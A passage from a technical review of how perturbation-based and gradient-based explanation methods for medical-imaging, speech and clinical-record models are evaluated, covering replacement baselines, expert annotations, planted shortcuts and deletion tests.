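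This works only if someone has marked the nodules, and it cannot reveal anything outside them. The researchers therefore also replaced regions where Sybil's internal attention weights were high. In one patient without cancer, half of the predicted risk came from two ECG electrodes on the skin. An explanation restricted to nodules would have left this as unexplained background risk.

They also inserted nodules from other patients into scans. For each of 240 pairings of a nodule with a scan, they tried about 900 positions. Sybil responded less to malignant nodules near the edge of the lung, where the most common type of lung cancer usually arises.

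With a transformer, one can remove an image patch without replacing it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a network that reads a breast MRI volume slice by slice and then combines the slices. They blocked selected patches in the attention calculation, so the rest of the network received no information from them. This avoids inventing tissue but requires access to the network's internals. If the network was trained only on complete scans, a scan with missing patches may still be off-distribution.

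An MRI examination often consists of several sequences, which show the same anatomy with different contrast. If each sequence counts separately, four sequences and 50 regions give 200 units. Replacing a tumour in only one sequence produces an examination in which the same tissue looks healthy in that sequence and diseased in the others. Leave-one-out may also give every sequence a low score because the tumour is still visible in the others. Replacing the region in all four sequences at once is more realistic, but it cannot show which sequence the model used, and the generator must make the four fills consistent.

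In breast MRI, doctors compare images taken before and after an injection of contrast agent. If a generator fills in the two images separately, small differences between the fills can look like tissue that has absorbed the agent. Removing an entire sequence can be more realistic than removing part of it, since some patients cannot have the injection. But the model's output is then informative only if its training data included incomplete examinations.

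### Do generated replacements improve faithfulness?

Geiger and colleagues compared replacements on manometry pictures, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, using expert outlines of the diseased area. They tested Integrated Gradients, a gradient method rather than a perturbation method. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image to the real scan, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between the scan and the baseline, so the baseline plays the same role as a replacement. The table gives the share of the total importance that was outside the expert outline, so lower figures are better.

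| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Generated healthy version (four variants) | 72–75% | 85–88% | 60–62% |

The generated baselines had a clear advantage on manometry and a smaller one on brain scans, but one variant did worse than blurring on chest X-rays. Even in the best maps, most of the importance fell outside the outline.

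These figures measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The method also favours this result, because Integrated Gradients gives exactly zero importance to any pixel that is the same in the scan and the baseline. If a model relies partly on a scanner label and the generator leaves the label in place, the label gets no importance and the lesion gets all of it. Geiger and colleagues prove that using a perfect healthy version of the scan as the baseline concentrates all importance on the diseased pixels, but their proof assumes that the model's output for that version is neutral, which it would not be in the label example.

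They also built synthetic images for which they knew the true healthy version. The maps became less accurate as the baseline moved from that version towards black. This supports using a realistic baseline, but it shows that the explanation was faithful only if the model had learned to rely on the planted features. Geiger and colleagues also ran deletion tests on the medical images, but did not trust them as a measure of faithfulness.

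Sobieski and colleagues tested a perturbation method. They first checked whether its images looked real by showing two radiologists 40 small cubes of lung, half real and half with a nodule removed. The radiologists were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing, though such a small test could miss a modest ability to spot the fakes. When the researchers hid parts of real scans, the generator's fills differed from the hidden tissue by 125 Hounsfield units (the brightness scale of CT), compared with 446 for filling the gap with the average value.

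They then measured how much each nodule's score varied. The scores barely changed over five runs of the generator, but on average they varied orders of magnitude more across four simple fills (two kinds of average, a median and a fixed value for lung tissue). A fairer test would have compared the four fills with four different generators rather than with repeated runs of one. Low variation also doesn't show that the scores are correct, since they can be consistently wrong.

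In a control experiment more relevant to faithfulness, the researchers used generated tissue to replace random parts of the lungs that had no nodules and received little of Sybil's attention. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, so the generated tissue alone had little effect on Sybil. Sridhar and colleagues, by contrast, found that black patches far from a tumour could change their model's diagnosis. But the two experiments used different models and scans. Neither tested whether generated fills give more faithful explanations than plain ones, so the main argument for generated fills is still their realism.

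Sobieski and colleagues also report that adding up the separate effects of the nodules reproduced Sybil's output exactly in most scans. This is partly arithmetic, because the sum is always exact for a scan with one nodule, and one of their two datasets averages about 1.5 nodules per scan.

### Laboratory values that depend on each other

Replacing a laboratory value with zero is worse than replacing a pixel with black, since nobody has a blood sodium of zero. The average is safer, but in intensive care the average patient is seriously ill. Laboratories publish normal ranges, so a healthy value for a single test is easy to find but hard to make consistent with the rest of the record.

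Suppose a patient with anaemia has 7 grams of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood, and red cells make up 21% of the blood's volume. The cells then contain 33 grams per decilitre, which is normal. If an explanation method changes the haemoglobin to a healthy 14 but keeps the red cell volume at 21%, the cells would have to contain 67 grams per decilitre, about twice as much as they can hold, so the altered record would be far outside the distribution of real records.

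Conditional replacement would draw a haemoglobin value that fits the red-cell volume, but that value would be close to the original 7, so haemoglobin would look unimportant. A blood gas test is the extreme case, because an equation links acidity, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate, and any two determine the third. Leave-one-out with conditional replacement would therefore score all three at zero. Treating such a group as one unit solves the problem, but doesn't show which of its members the model used.

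### Tests that nobody ordered

Missing values in a patient record are rarely missing at random. Doctors order a lactate test when a patient looks very ill, so a missing result suggests that nobody was worried. *TS-Diffusion* (2023) describes a related pattern, which it calls informative sampling, in which patients in an abnormal state have measurements taken more often. A model that predicts the risk of death, for example, can learn to use the decision to test as well as the result.

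| Lactate entry in the record | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 4.0 mmol/l (high) | 30% |
| 1.0 mmol/l (normal) | 12% |
| Not measured | 5% |

For the patient with a lactate of 4.0, replacing the result with a normal one lowers the predicted risk by 18 points, while deleting it lowers the risk by 25. The extra 7 points come from the doctor's decision to order the test. Deleting the entry and attributing all 25 points to lactate therefore combines the effect of that decision with the effect of the result. Treating the two as separate units is clearer, but the method must then avoid creating contradictory records, such as one with a result for a test marked as not done.

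A generator could learn both the clinical values and the pattern of which ones are missing. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) presents a model that does this, although its purpose is to produce synthetic data. Testing habits vary between hospitals, so a generator trained in one hospital may produce unrealistic patterns of missing values for another.

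### Measurements over time

Deleting one hour's heart rate has little effect if the readings before and after it are almost the same. A common way to fill the gap is to repeat the previous value, which keeps the record realistic but changes its meaning. If a patient's lactate is falling after treatment, repeating the earlier value makes it look as if the treatment has stopped working.

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) proposes FIT, a method for models that update a prediction as new measurements arrive. FIT measures how well one new observation, without the others from the same moment, accounts for the change in the prediction.

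1. Train a generator on patient records to predict the next set of measurements from the earlier ones. It produces a multivariate normal distribution, which includes the correlations between measurements.
2. At the time of interest, record the model's prediction before and after the new measurements arrive.
3. Keep one new observation, such as lactate. Draw values for all the others from the generator's distribution, conditional on the patient's history and on that lactate value.
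4. Run the model on the completed record, repeat with new draws, and average the predictions.
5. Calculate the score:

score = KL(new ‖ old) − KL(new ‖ kept only)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SPES also uses. The first term measures how far the prediction moved when all the measurements arrived, and the second measures how much of that movement the kept observation doesn't explain. If the predicted risk rises from 20% to 60%, the first term is 0.38.

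| Observation kept | Average predicted risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 50% | 0.36 |
| Heart rate | 25% | 0.11 |
| Temperature | 15% | −0.15 |

Lactate alone accounts for nearly all of the change. Temperature has a negative score because on its own it would have moved the prediction in the wrong direction. The method can also keep a group of observations, such as a set of blood tests. This is useful when a combination matters, as when heart rate and blood pressure change independently of each other.

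FIT handles duplicate evidence better than leave-one-out. If two tests each reveal the same problem, keeping either one reproduces the prediction, so both get high scores. But because FIT uses conditional replacement, it can also give a high score to a test that the model doesn't use.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated records in which they knew which observations determined the outcome. They measured how often a method ranked an important observation above an unimportant one (guessing would score 50%). In the simplest simulation, where a spike in one series triggered the outcome, FIT scored 97%. A simpler method, which replaces values with random ones from the same series, scored 94%, but it did better than FIT on a second measure that penalises false alarms more heavily.

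The gap was wider in two simulations where the relevant series changed over time, at 80% against 55% in one and 72% against 59% in the other. But FIT scored only 0.17 and 0.16 out of 1 on the second measure, so many of the observations it ranked highly were false alarms. The first of these two simulations also drew its data from multivariate normal distributions, as FIT's generator assumes, whereas real laboratory values are often skewed and can jump after treatment.

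FIT also misses delayed effects. If a model raises its prediction only several hours after a kidney test worsens, the test result cannot get a positive score because the prediction does not change when the result arrives. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) instead replaces a measurement over a window of several time steps and examines the prediction at the end of the window. Its generator uses only data from before the window, so the new values fit the patient's past but may contradict other measurements taken within the window.

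## Tests against expert annotation and planted causes

Tonekaboni and colleagues could score FIT's explanations because they had written the rule that decided each simulated outcome. Nobody has such a rule for a network trained on real recordings or X-rays. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that real images have no well-defined correct explanation, because a model may rely on shortcuts that differ greatly from what a person would look for. Some researchers therefore compare explanations with an expert's marking of where the evidence is. Others alter the input, the training data or the model, so that they know at least part of the reason for a prediction.

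### Phonemes marked by linguists

TIMIT is a collection of recorded English sentences in which linguists marked where every phoneme (a single speech sound) starts and ends. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used TIMIT to test LIME on a phoneme recogniser. They took one recording from each of 630 speakers, all reading the same sentence. They chose phonemes instead of words because recognisers often infer words from context.

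For each phoneme in the transcript, their program silenced random segments of the recording, aligned the new transcript with the original, and recorded a 1 if the phoneme remained and a 0 if not. LIME then fitted its linear model to these ones and zeros. The researchers compared three versions. Plain LIME silenced the linguists' segments anywhere in the recording. The second version silenced them only within a short window that slid along the recording. The third also used a sliding window, but cut the sound into equal 70-millisecond slices, slightly shorter than the average annotated segment (78 milliseconds).

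The table shows how often the annotated segment was among those that LIME ranked highest.

| Version | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Random ranking, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% | 6% |
| Sliding window | 49% | 76% | 83% | 9% |
| Sliding window, equal slices | 86% | 96% | 97% | 12% |

The 96% is inflated by a lenient scoring rule. Equal slices ignore the boundaries between phonemes, so about 40% of the annotated segments overlap more than one slice, usually two. Wu and colleagues counted a success if any of the overlapping slices was in the top three, and they acknowledge that this makes high scores easier to achieve.

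Overlap probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. If LIME had succeeded on every phoneme that overlaps several slices and stayed at 49% on the rest, the top-1 figure would be 69% rather than 86%. Short phonemes may account for some of the difference. A phoneme that lasts 40 milliseconds shares its slice with its neighbours, so LIME is scored as correct for choosing a slice that contains mostly other sounds.

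The sliding window also has an advantage because it assumes that the cause of a phoneme is nearby, and the annotated segment always is. The random ranking draws on the whole recording, so a random choice among the segments close to the phoneme would have been a fairer comparison. The test includes many voices, but it covers only one sequence of sounds because everyone read the same sentence.

Plain LIME's top three segments included the annotated one for 54% of the phonemes in women's recordings and 62% in men's. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the recogniser's training data, in which 70% of the speakers were men. If they are right, the lower score may be partly due to the recogniser rather than LIME, because a recogniser that handles women's voices less well may also rely on less relevant parts of the sound.

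The annotation shows where a phoneme is, but not which sound the recogniser used to identify it. Neighbouring sounds overlap, so a recogniser could identify a consonant partly from the vowel before it. An explanation that correctly highlighted the vowel would then fail the test.

One partial remedy is to compare explanations with the model's own output as well as with human labels. *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales* (2026) does this for the written explanations a speech model gives when it grades language learners' pronunciation. For whole sentences, the explanations agreed strongly with the model's grades. They seldom mentioned particular phonemes, and when they did, they agreed only weakly with either the model's or the human grades. This comparison can identify explanations that are clearly wrong because they contradict the model's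 grade, but an explanation may agree with the grade and still give the wrong reason for it.

### Radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays

The best-known comparison of this kind in medicine is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in October 2022. They tested seven kinds of heat map. Only one, occlusion, is a perturbation method. It covered 40-by-40-pixel squares on 320-by-320-pixel X-rays, which gives 64 units per image. The other six, including Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, use the network's internals.

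Two radiologists outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree with each other. The researchers scored both the heat maps and the second group of radiologists against the first group's outlines, using two measures:

- Overlap is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside either. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and a map highlights 400, including the whole lesion, the overlap is 0.25.
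- The hit rate is how often the single most important pixel falls inside the outline. The map in the previous example could still score a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. On average over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Small findings and those with complicated shapes were the hardest. Saporta and colleagues suspect the cause is Grad-CAM's coarse 14 by 14 grid, in which each cell covers a square about 140 pixels wide on a typical full-size X-ray.

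Radiologists also disagree about where a disease ends. Their overlap was highest for an enlarged heart, at only 0.72. For two findings with indistinct edges, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than theirs. A low overlap can therefore reflect an unclear boundary, so Saporta and colleagues recommend also reporting the hit rate.

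The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Yet the most important pixel on the Grad-CAM map was on a device in only 36% of cases. The network may have recognised the devices from something around them, or it may have used the devices themselves while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place.

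Saporta and colleagues point out that a low score can mean either that the model is bad and the map shows this faithfully, or that the model is good and the map is misleading. Comparing the map with expert outlines cannot distinguish the two cases, and in the second, a hospital might reject a model that works. The researchers conclude that hospitals should not use these maps to judge whether a model relies on the right part of the image.

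A high score is ambiguous too, because a map can match the annotation by coincidence. The heart is in roughly the same place in every patient, so a map that always highlights the middle of the chest will usually overlap an enlarged heart, whatever part of the image the model uses.

Building a model whose map is part of its calculation can reduce the ambiguity. *MedicalPatchNet*, a later design tested on the same radiologists' outlines, classifies patches of the X-ray and combines the results. When its map misses a disease, the patch scores are wrong, so the error is in the model. It was nearly as accurate as a standard network on the ten findings, with an average AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.908.

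Other later results for Grad-CAM have been much better. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of lung lesions on 912 CT images, and a hit rate of 91%. This is as high as the best agreement between the radiologists in the X-ray study. However, it comes from one model trained to detect one disease, and CT shows lesions without the ribs and heart in front of them. Such different figures for the same method suggest that its agreement with experts depends heavily on the model and the type of image.

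### Heat maps that barely depend on the patient or the model

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested how well a map could locate an abnormality without using the patient's own X-ray. They averaged the radiologists' outlines from their training and validation X-rays into a single map and used it for every new patient. They compared this map with eight heat-map methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. All eight methods use gradients, and none is a perturbation method.

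Their measure combines precision (the share of highlighted pixels inside the outline) and recall (the share of the outline that is highlighted) over all possible highlighting thresholds. On pneumonia, the average map, which does not depend on the patient's X-ray, scored 0.465 and beat every method except XRAI, which scored 0.519. XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image instead of showing single pixels. On pneumothorax, XRAI was again the only method that located the disease significantly better than the average map, and four methods did significantly worse.

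The same researchers then ran a test that needs no expert. If a heat map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had introduced this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Arun and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Make heat maps for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights in its last layer with random numbers and make the maps again.
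3. Continue layer by layer towards the input until all the weights are random and the network knows nothing about X-rays.
4. Compare the final maps with the originals using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical and 0 means no similarity.
5. Pass the method if this similarity is lower than the average similarity between the trained network's maps for different X-rays.

They also trained a second network of the same design on the same data and checked whether its maps resembled the first network's, requiring an SSIM of at least 0.5. The table gives the results for pneumothorax first and pneumonia second.

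| Method | Beats the average map | Passes the random-weights test | Similar maps after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No / No | No / Yes | No / No |
| SmoothGrad | No / No | No / Yes | No / No |
| Integrated Gradients | No / No | No / No | No / No |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | No / No | No / Yes | No / No |
| Grad-CAM | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| XRAI | Yes / Yes | No / No | Yes / Yes |
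| Guided backpropagation | No / No | Yes / Yes | No / Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No / No | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

Every method failed at least one criterion. XRAI agreed best with the radiologists but failed the random-weights test on both datasets, because its maps changed too little when the network's weights were randomized. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with experts would therefore have picked one that failed this test. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps from the random network matched the radiologists' boxes better than its maps from the trained network.

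Passing the random-weights test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights change and still misrepresent the prediction. The threshold for passing also varies between methods. A method that produces similar maps for every patient has a higher threshold and can pass more easily. Because Arun and colleagues applied the threshold only after randomising every layer, a method can pass even if it ignores the last few layers. Guided backpropagation passed on both datasets, although Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies showing that methods of its type are insensitive to the weights in a network's later layers.

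The retraining test is a weaker test of faithfulness, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence, and then their maps should differ. Arun and colleagues concede that the maps need not agree. But the differences were large. On pneumothorax, the similarity between the two networks' maps ranged from 0.18 for SmoothGrad to 0.64 for XRAI. A doctor could therefore see quite different explanations after a routine update that left the model's accuracy unchanged.

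LIME, SHAP and occlusion calculate their scores from the model's outputs, so the scores will normally change if random weights change how the outputs respond. These results don't show whether the methods find the right cause.

### Planting a cause in music

Praher and colleagues tested LIME directly by planting a cause for a singing detector's errors. The detector's error rate is about 11.5%. They ran four experiments with LIME set up as described earlier, using 20 tiles per spectrogram and 8,192 altered copies for each explanation.

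In their first test, Praher and colleagues used obvious causes. They took an excerpt without singing from each song and drew shapes on its spectrogram until the network classified it as containing singing. In the examples they show, the three tiles LIME ranked highest covered the drawings, and its linear model fitted the network's outputs well. They remark that a researcher who stopped here might conclude that LIME could be trusted.

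For the remaining experiments, the researchers planted changes too faint for a listener to notice. They used the network's gradients to calculate changes that would reverse its answer, and applied each one to either the waveform or the spectrogram. From each of 16 songs, they chose ten excerpts whose classification had switched from "no singing" to "singing" and ten that had switched the other way.

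In the second experiment, the researchers used LIME to explain the network's wrong answer. They then added the planted change to the original excerpt, but only in LIME's top three tiles. If LIME had found the cause, this partial change should often have flipped the answer again. They repeated the test with every tile that had a positive weight, and with the same number of tiles chosen by the strength of the planted change. The table shows how often the answer flipped.

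| Planted change | LIME's top three tiles | All tiles with positive weights | Same number of tiles, chosen by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, "no singing" to "singing" | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| Waveform, "singing" to "no singing" | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Spectrogram, "no singing" to "singing" | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Spectrogram, "singing" to "no singing" | 32% | 44% | 55% |

LIME's top three tiles flipped only 21% to 53% of the answers, perhaps partly because three tiles are often too few, whichever ones are chosen. But the last column shows that tiles chosen by strength did better than the same number of LIME's tiles in all four cases. This was also true for almost any fixed number of tiles from 1 to 20. A real user couldn't choose tiles this way, because they wouldn't know what had been planted.

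A reasonable objection to this test is that the planted change caused the answer to switch, but LIME explains the whole output, which also depends on the music. Suppose a guitar that sounds a little like a voice brings the output to 0.45, and the planted change raises it to 0.55, above the network's threshold of 0.51. The guitar accounts for most of the output, so LIME would be right to rank its tiles first, but the test would count this as a failure.

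In the third experiment, Praher and colleagues made the target clearer by keeping the planted change only in the one, three or five tiles where it was strongest. They used only excerpts in which this smaller change still reversed the answer, and had LIME select the same number of tiles. With one altered tile, LIME picked the right one in fewer than half of the excerpts. A random guess would succeed 5% of the time, so LIME may have detected something, but not reliably. With three or five altered tiles, it rarely found all of them. The objection about the guitar still applies, because excerpts whose answer a single tile can reverse were probably close to the threshold already.

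The fourth experiment tested whether users could use R², the usual measure of how well LIME's linear model fits, to tell right explanations from wrong ones. On average, R² was only slightly higher when LIME had found the altered tile, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. A good fit therefore doesn't show that LIME has found the cause. LIME gives no other warning, since its wrong explanations list tiles and weights just as its right ones do.

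This is stronger evidence about faithfulness than the phoneme test, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. Its scope is narrower, though, because faint adversarial changes are unlike anything in ordinary recordings. Their effect may also disappear when LIME replaces half of the surrounding tiles. Praher and colleagues cite an experiment by Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer, who planted similar changes in selected parts of photographs and found that LIME located them better than other methods did, though this may only mean that the other methods were worse. The phoneme and singing results are compatible if LIME finds strong, local causes well and faint ones badly, as the drawings also suggest.

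### Synthetic images

Researchers can avoid competing causes by making the images themselves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape has a random colour, size and position, and the test images have different backgrounds from the training images, so it is reasonable to assume that a network that names the shape correctly is using the shape. The network may still use only part of it, such as one corner of a triangle, and a map that highlighted only that corner would be faithful but get a lower score.

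*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data, Grad-CAM's overlap with the planted feature was 31%, compared with 87% for an older generative method and 91% for the paper's own generative method. Some of the difference comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. The comparison also favours generative methods, because a map of what distinguishes two groups of images will find the planted feature even if a particular classifier uses something else.

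### Planting a hospital tag in X-rays

In medicine, causes that nobody planted are more worrying. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. To study this problem under controlled conditions, they added false signals to hand X-rays that a network sorts into five age groups, to knee X-rays that it grades for arthritis, and to photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class, such as children before puberty, so the network could learn it as a shortcut.

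They confirmed that the network had done so by adding the signal to images that it did not already assign to that class. The spurious score is the share of these images that switched to the class. They called a network flawed if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class. This check is itself a perturbation, and anyone who suspects a particular tag can run it without a heat map.

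The researchers tested four gradient-based methods, but not LIME or SHAP. They compared each heat map of a tagged hand X-ray with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The table gives the similarity (SSIM).

| Method | Flawed network, which uses the tag | Normal network, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
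| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but also, somewhat less strongly, when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore reject a good model. All four methods did poorly at showing that the network relied on the blurred background.

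A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at X-rays without one. The researchers simulated this by comparing the flawed and normal networks' maps of the same untagged hand X-rays. For three of the methods, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, so the maps differed. But a user normally has only one network and can't make this comparison. Even with a second network, the difference would be hard to interpret, because Arun and colleagues found differences at least as large between two ordinary networks trained on the same data.

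This helps to explain the disagreement with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). In those experiments, a trained classifier labeled explanations as coming from a flawed or a normal model. It did better than chance with every type of explanation, even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the planted signal. Heat maps were among the most informative types. But training such a classifier requires examples of explanations from both flawed and normal models, which a hospital that suspects nothing would not have.

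### Whether people notice the planted signal

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The study used the dog-breed network rather than a medical one. Participants saw the network's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told half of the groups about possible false signals.

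They tested one heat-map method, SmoothGrad, and two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence ranking. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept, such as stripes or a tag, that the user defines with example images. Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
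|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked without a warning, because no unwarned group clearly rejected the flawed network. Only people who were warned and saw TCAV did, giving it a median rating of 2. But this conclusion depends on what counts as working. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed network 3 and the normal one 4, while those without explanations rated both 4. These explanations seem to have made people less confident in the flawed network, though not enough to reject it.

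TCAV's success also depended on someone thinking of the right concept to test. Heat maps similarly require someone to look at images that contain the false signal and recognise it as suspicious. The students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study noticed snow in LIME's explanations of wolf photographs, but snow is easy to see and name. Adebayo and colleagues report that a separate 2021 study by Zhou and others also found heat-map-style methods ineffective for invisible signals.

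### Searching for shortcuts automatically

More recent work tries to rely less on people looking at one image at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that most checks of this kind are anecdotal and assume that a person can see the shortcut. Its method, OSCAR, turns heat maps into profiles of how important each region is, then uses correlations between the profiles to find regions linked to a sensitive patient attribute. It works with any model and any heat-map method. The user has to choose the attribute, but doesn't need to know where or how it appears in the image. Pooling the heat maps will not correct them if they are consistently unfaithful.

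Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of an image. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that datasets for training detectors of AI-generated images commonly store real photographs as JPEG files and generated ones as PNG files. A detector can learn to recognise traces of the file format, which may be spread over the whole image. A heat map could then correctly show which pixels the detector used without revealing that the file format was the reason. The paper therefore argues for removing such shortcuts from the data before evaluating any explanation.

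## Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes units of the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and records how quickly the model's output falls. It is popular largely because it requires only a model, an input and an explanation, not a radiologist's outline or a planted cause.

### How the tests run

1. Sort the units from most to least important according to the explanation.
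2. Remove the top few per cent, put a replacement in their place, and record the model's confidence in the class that the explanation is about.
3. Remove the next few per cent and record the confidence again. Repeat until nothing of the original is left.
4. Plot the confidence against the share removed and calculate the area under the curve.

An insertion test starts with everything replaced and restores the most important units first. A good explanation should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

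Suppose a scan has four units and the model is 90% confident that it shows a tumour.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Least important first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

The area is a sum of narrow strips:

area = Σ Δ · (cₖ + cₖ₊₁) / 2

where cₖ is the confidence after k steps and Δ is the share removed at each step, here 0.25. The insertion area for this scan is also 0.66, because restoring the most important units first produces the same altered images as removing the least important ones first, only in reverse order. Trędowicz and colleagues do not report the two separately for this reason.

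Both tests use only the ranking of the units. A heat map that gives two regions 51 and 49 points gets the same score as one that gives them 99 and 1, so a good score does not show that the map's values are in the right proportion.

Researchers can draw the curve for a single input or average it over a dataset. A steep initial drop can mean that removing the pixels confused the network, rather than that those pixels contained most of the evidence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that calls the procedure pixel flipping, compared three explanation methods on two image networks. Removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, a problem it did not find with occlusion.

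### The same replacement on both sides

A deletion test perturbs the input, so it has the same replacement problem as the explanations it is meant to check. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) point out in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that Shapley explanations and pixel flipping both rely on removing features.

A deletion test can be circular when it evaluates a leave-one-out explanation. If the test removes one unit at a time and uses the same replacement as leave-one-out, its first step repeats a measurement already used to compute the explanation. No other ranking can produce a larger drop at that step, because leave-one-out ranks first the unit whose removal causes the largest drop.

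The problem is worse when the drop is an artefact. In the brain-scan example, black patches pushed the model towards "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. A deletion test that used black patches would confirm the misleading weights LIME gives to ordinary tissue, because the patches would cause the same drop in both.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) contains a possible case. To reduce the influence of off-distribution inputs, it modifies RISE, which explains a prediction by covering the image with many random masks. It also modifies the deletion test. On one network, the modified RISE lowered the area by 14% in the ordinary test and 25% in the modified test, and on another by 7% and 16%.

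The modified test may be a better measure of explanation quality, or it may be biased towards an explainer built on the same idea. The percentages also overstate the difference between the two tests, because the areas in the modified test were smaller to begin with. On the first network, the area fell by 0.057 in the ordinary test and by 0.064 in the modified one.

A random ordering of the units is a useful control. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included one in a comparison of explanation methods and concluded that the output falls in these tests both because information is lost and because the altered image is strange. A random ordering shows roughly how much the output falls when the units are chosen without regard to their importance. If an explanation scores no better than the random ordering, the test provides no evidence for it.

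### Breast MRI with four kinds of removal

Poolpol and colleagues used this control to compare replacements. Their dataset has 1,022 MRI samples, each showing one breast and labeled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They split it by patient into 792 samples for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing.

They tested seven heat-map methods, none of which perturbs the input:

- Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the transformer's attention weights.
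- Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine those weights with gradients.
- Grad-CAM and HiResCAM combine gradients with the network's internal activations. HiResCAM skips the step in which Grad-CAM averages the gradients.

The researchers removed patches in 5% steps and tested four ways of removing them. Three of these were to replace the patch with black, with white, or with the darkest value in the scan itself. The scans had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Black was set to −10, which is darker than anything in the test scans, and white to +10.

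The fourth was attention masking, which removes a patch inside the network. A transformer updates its description of each patch with a weighted average of information from the others. If three patches have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the first sets its weight to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

The table gives the deletion areas for maps of a particular class, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better.

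| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Best method's lead over random | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.176 |

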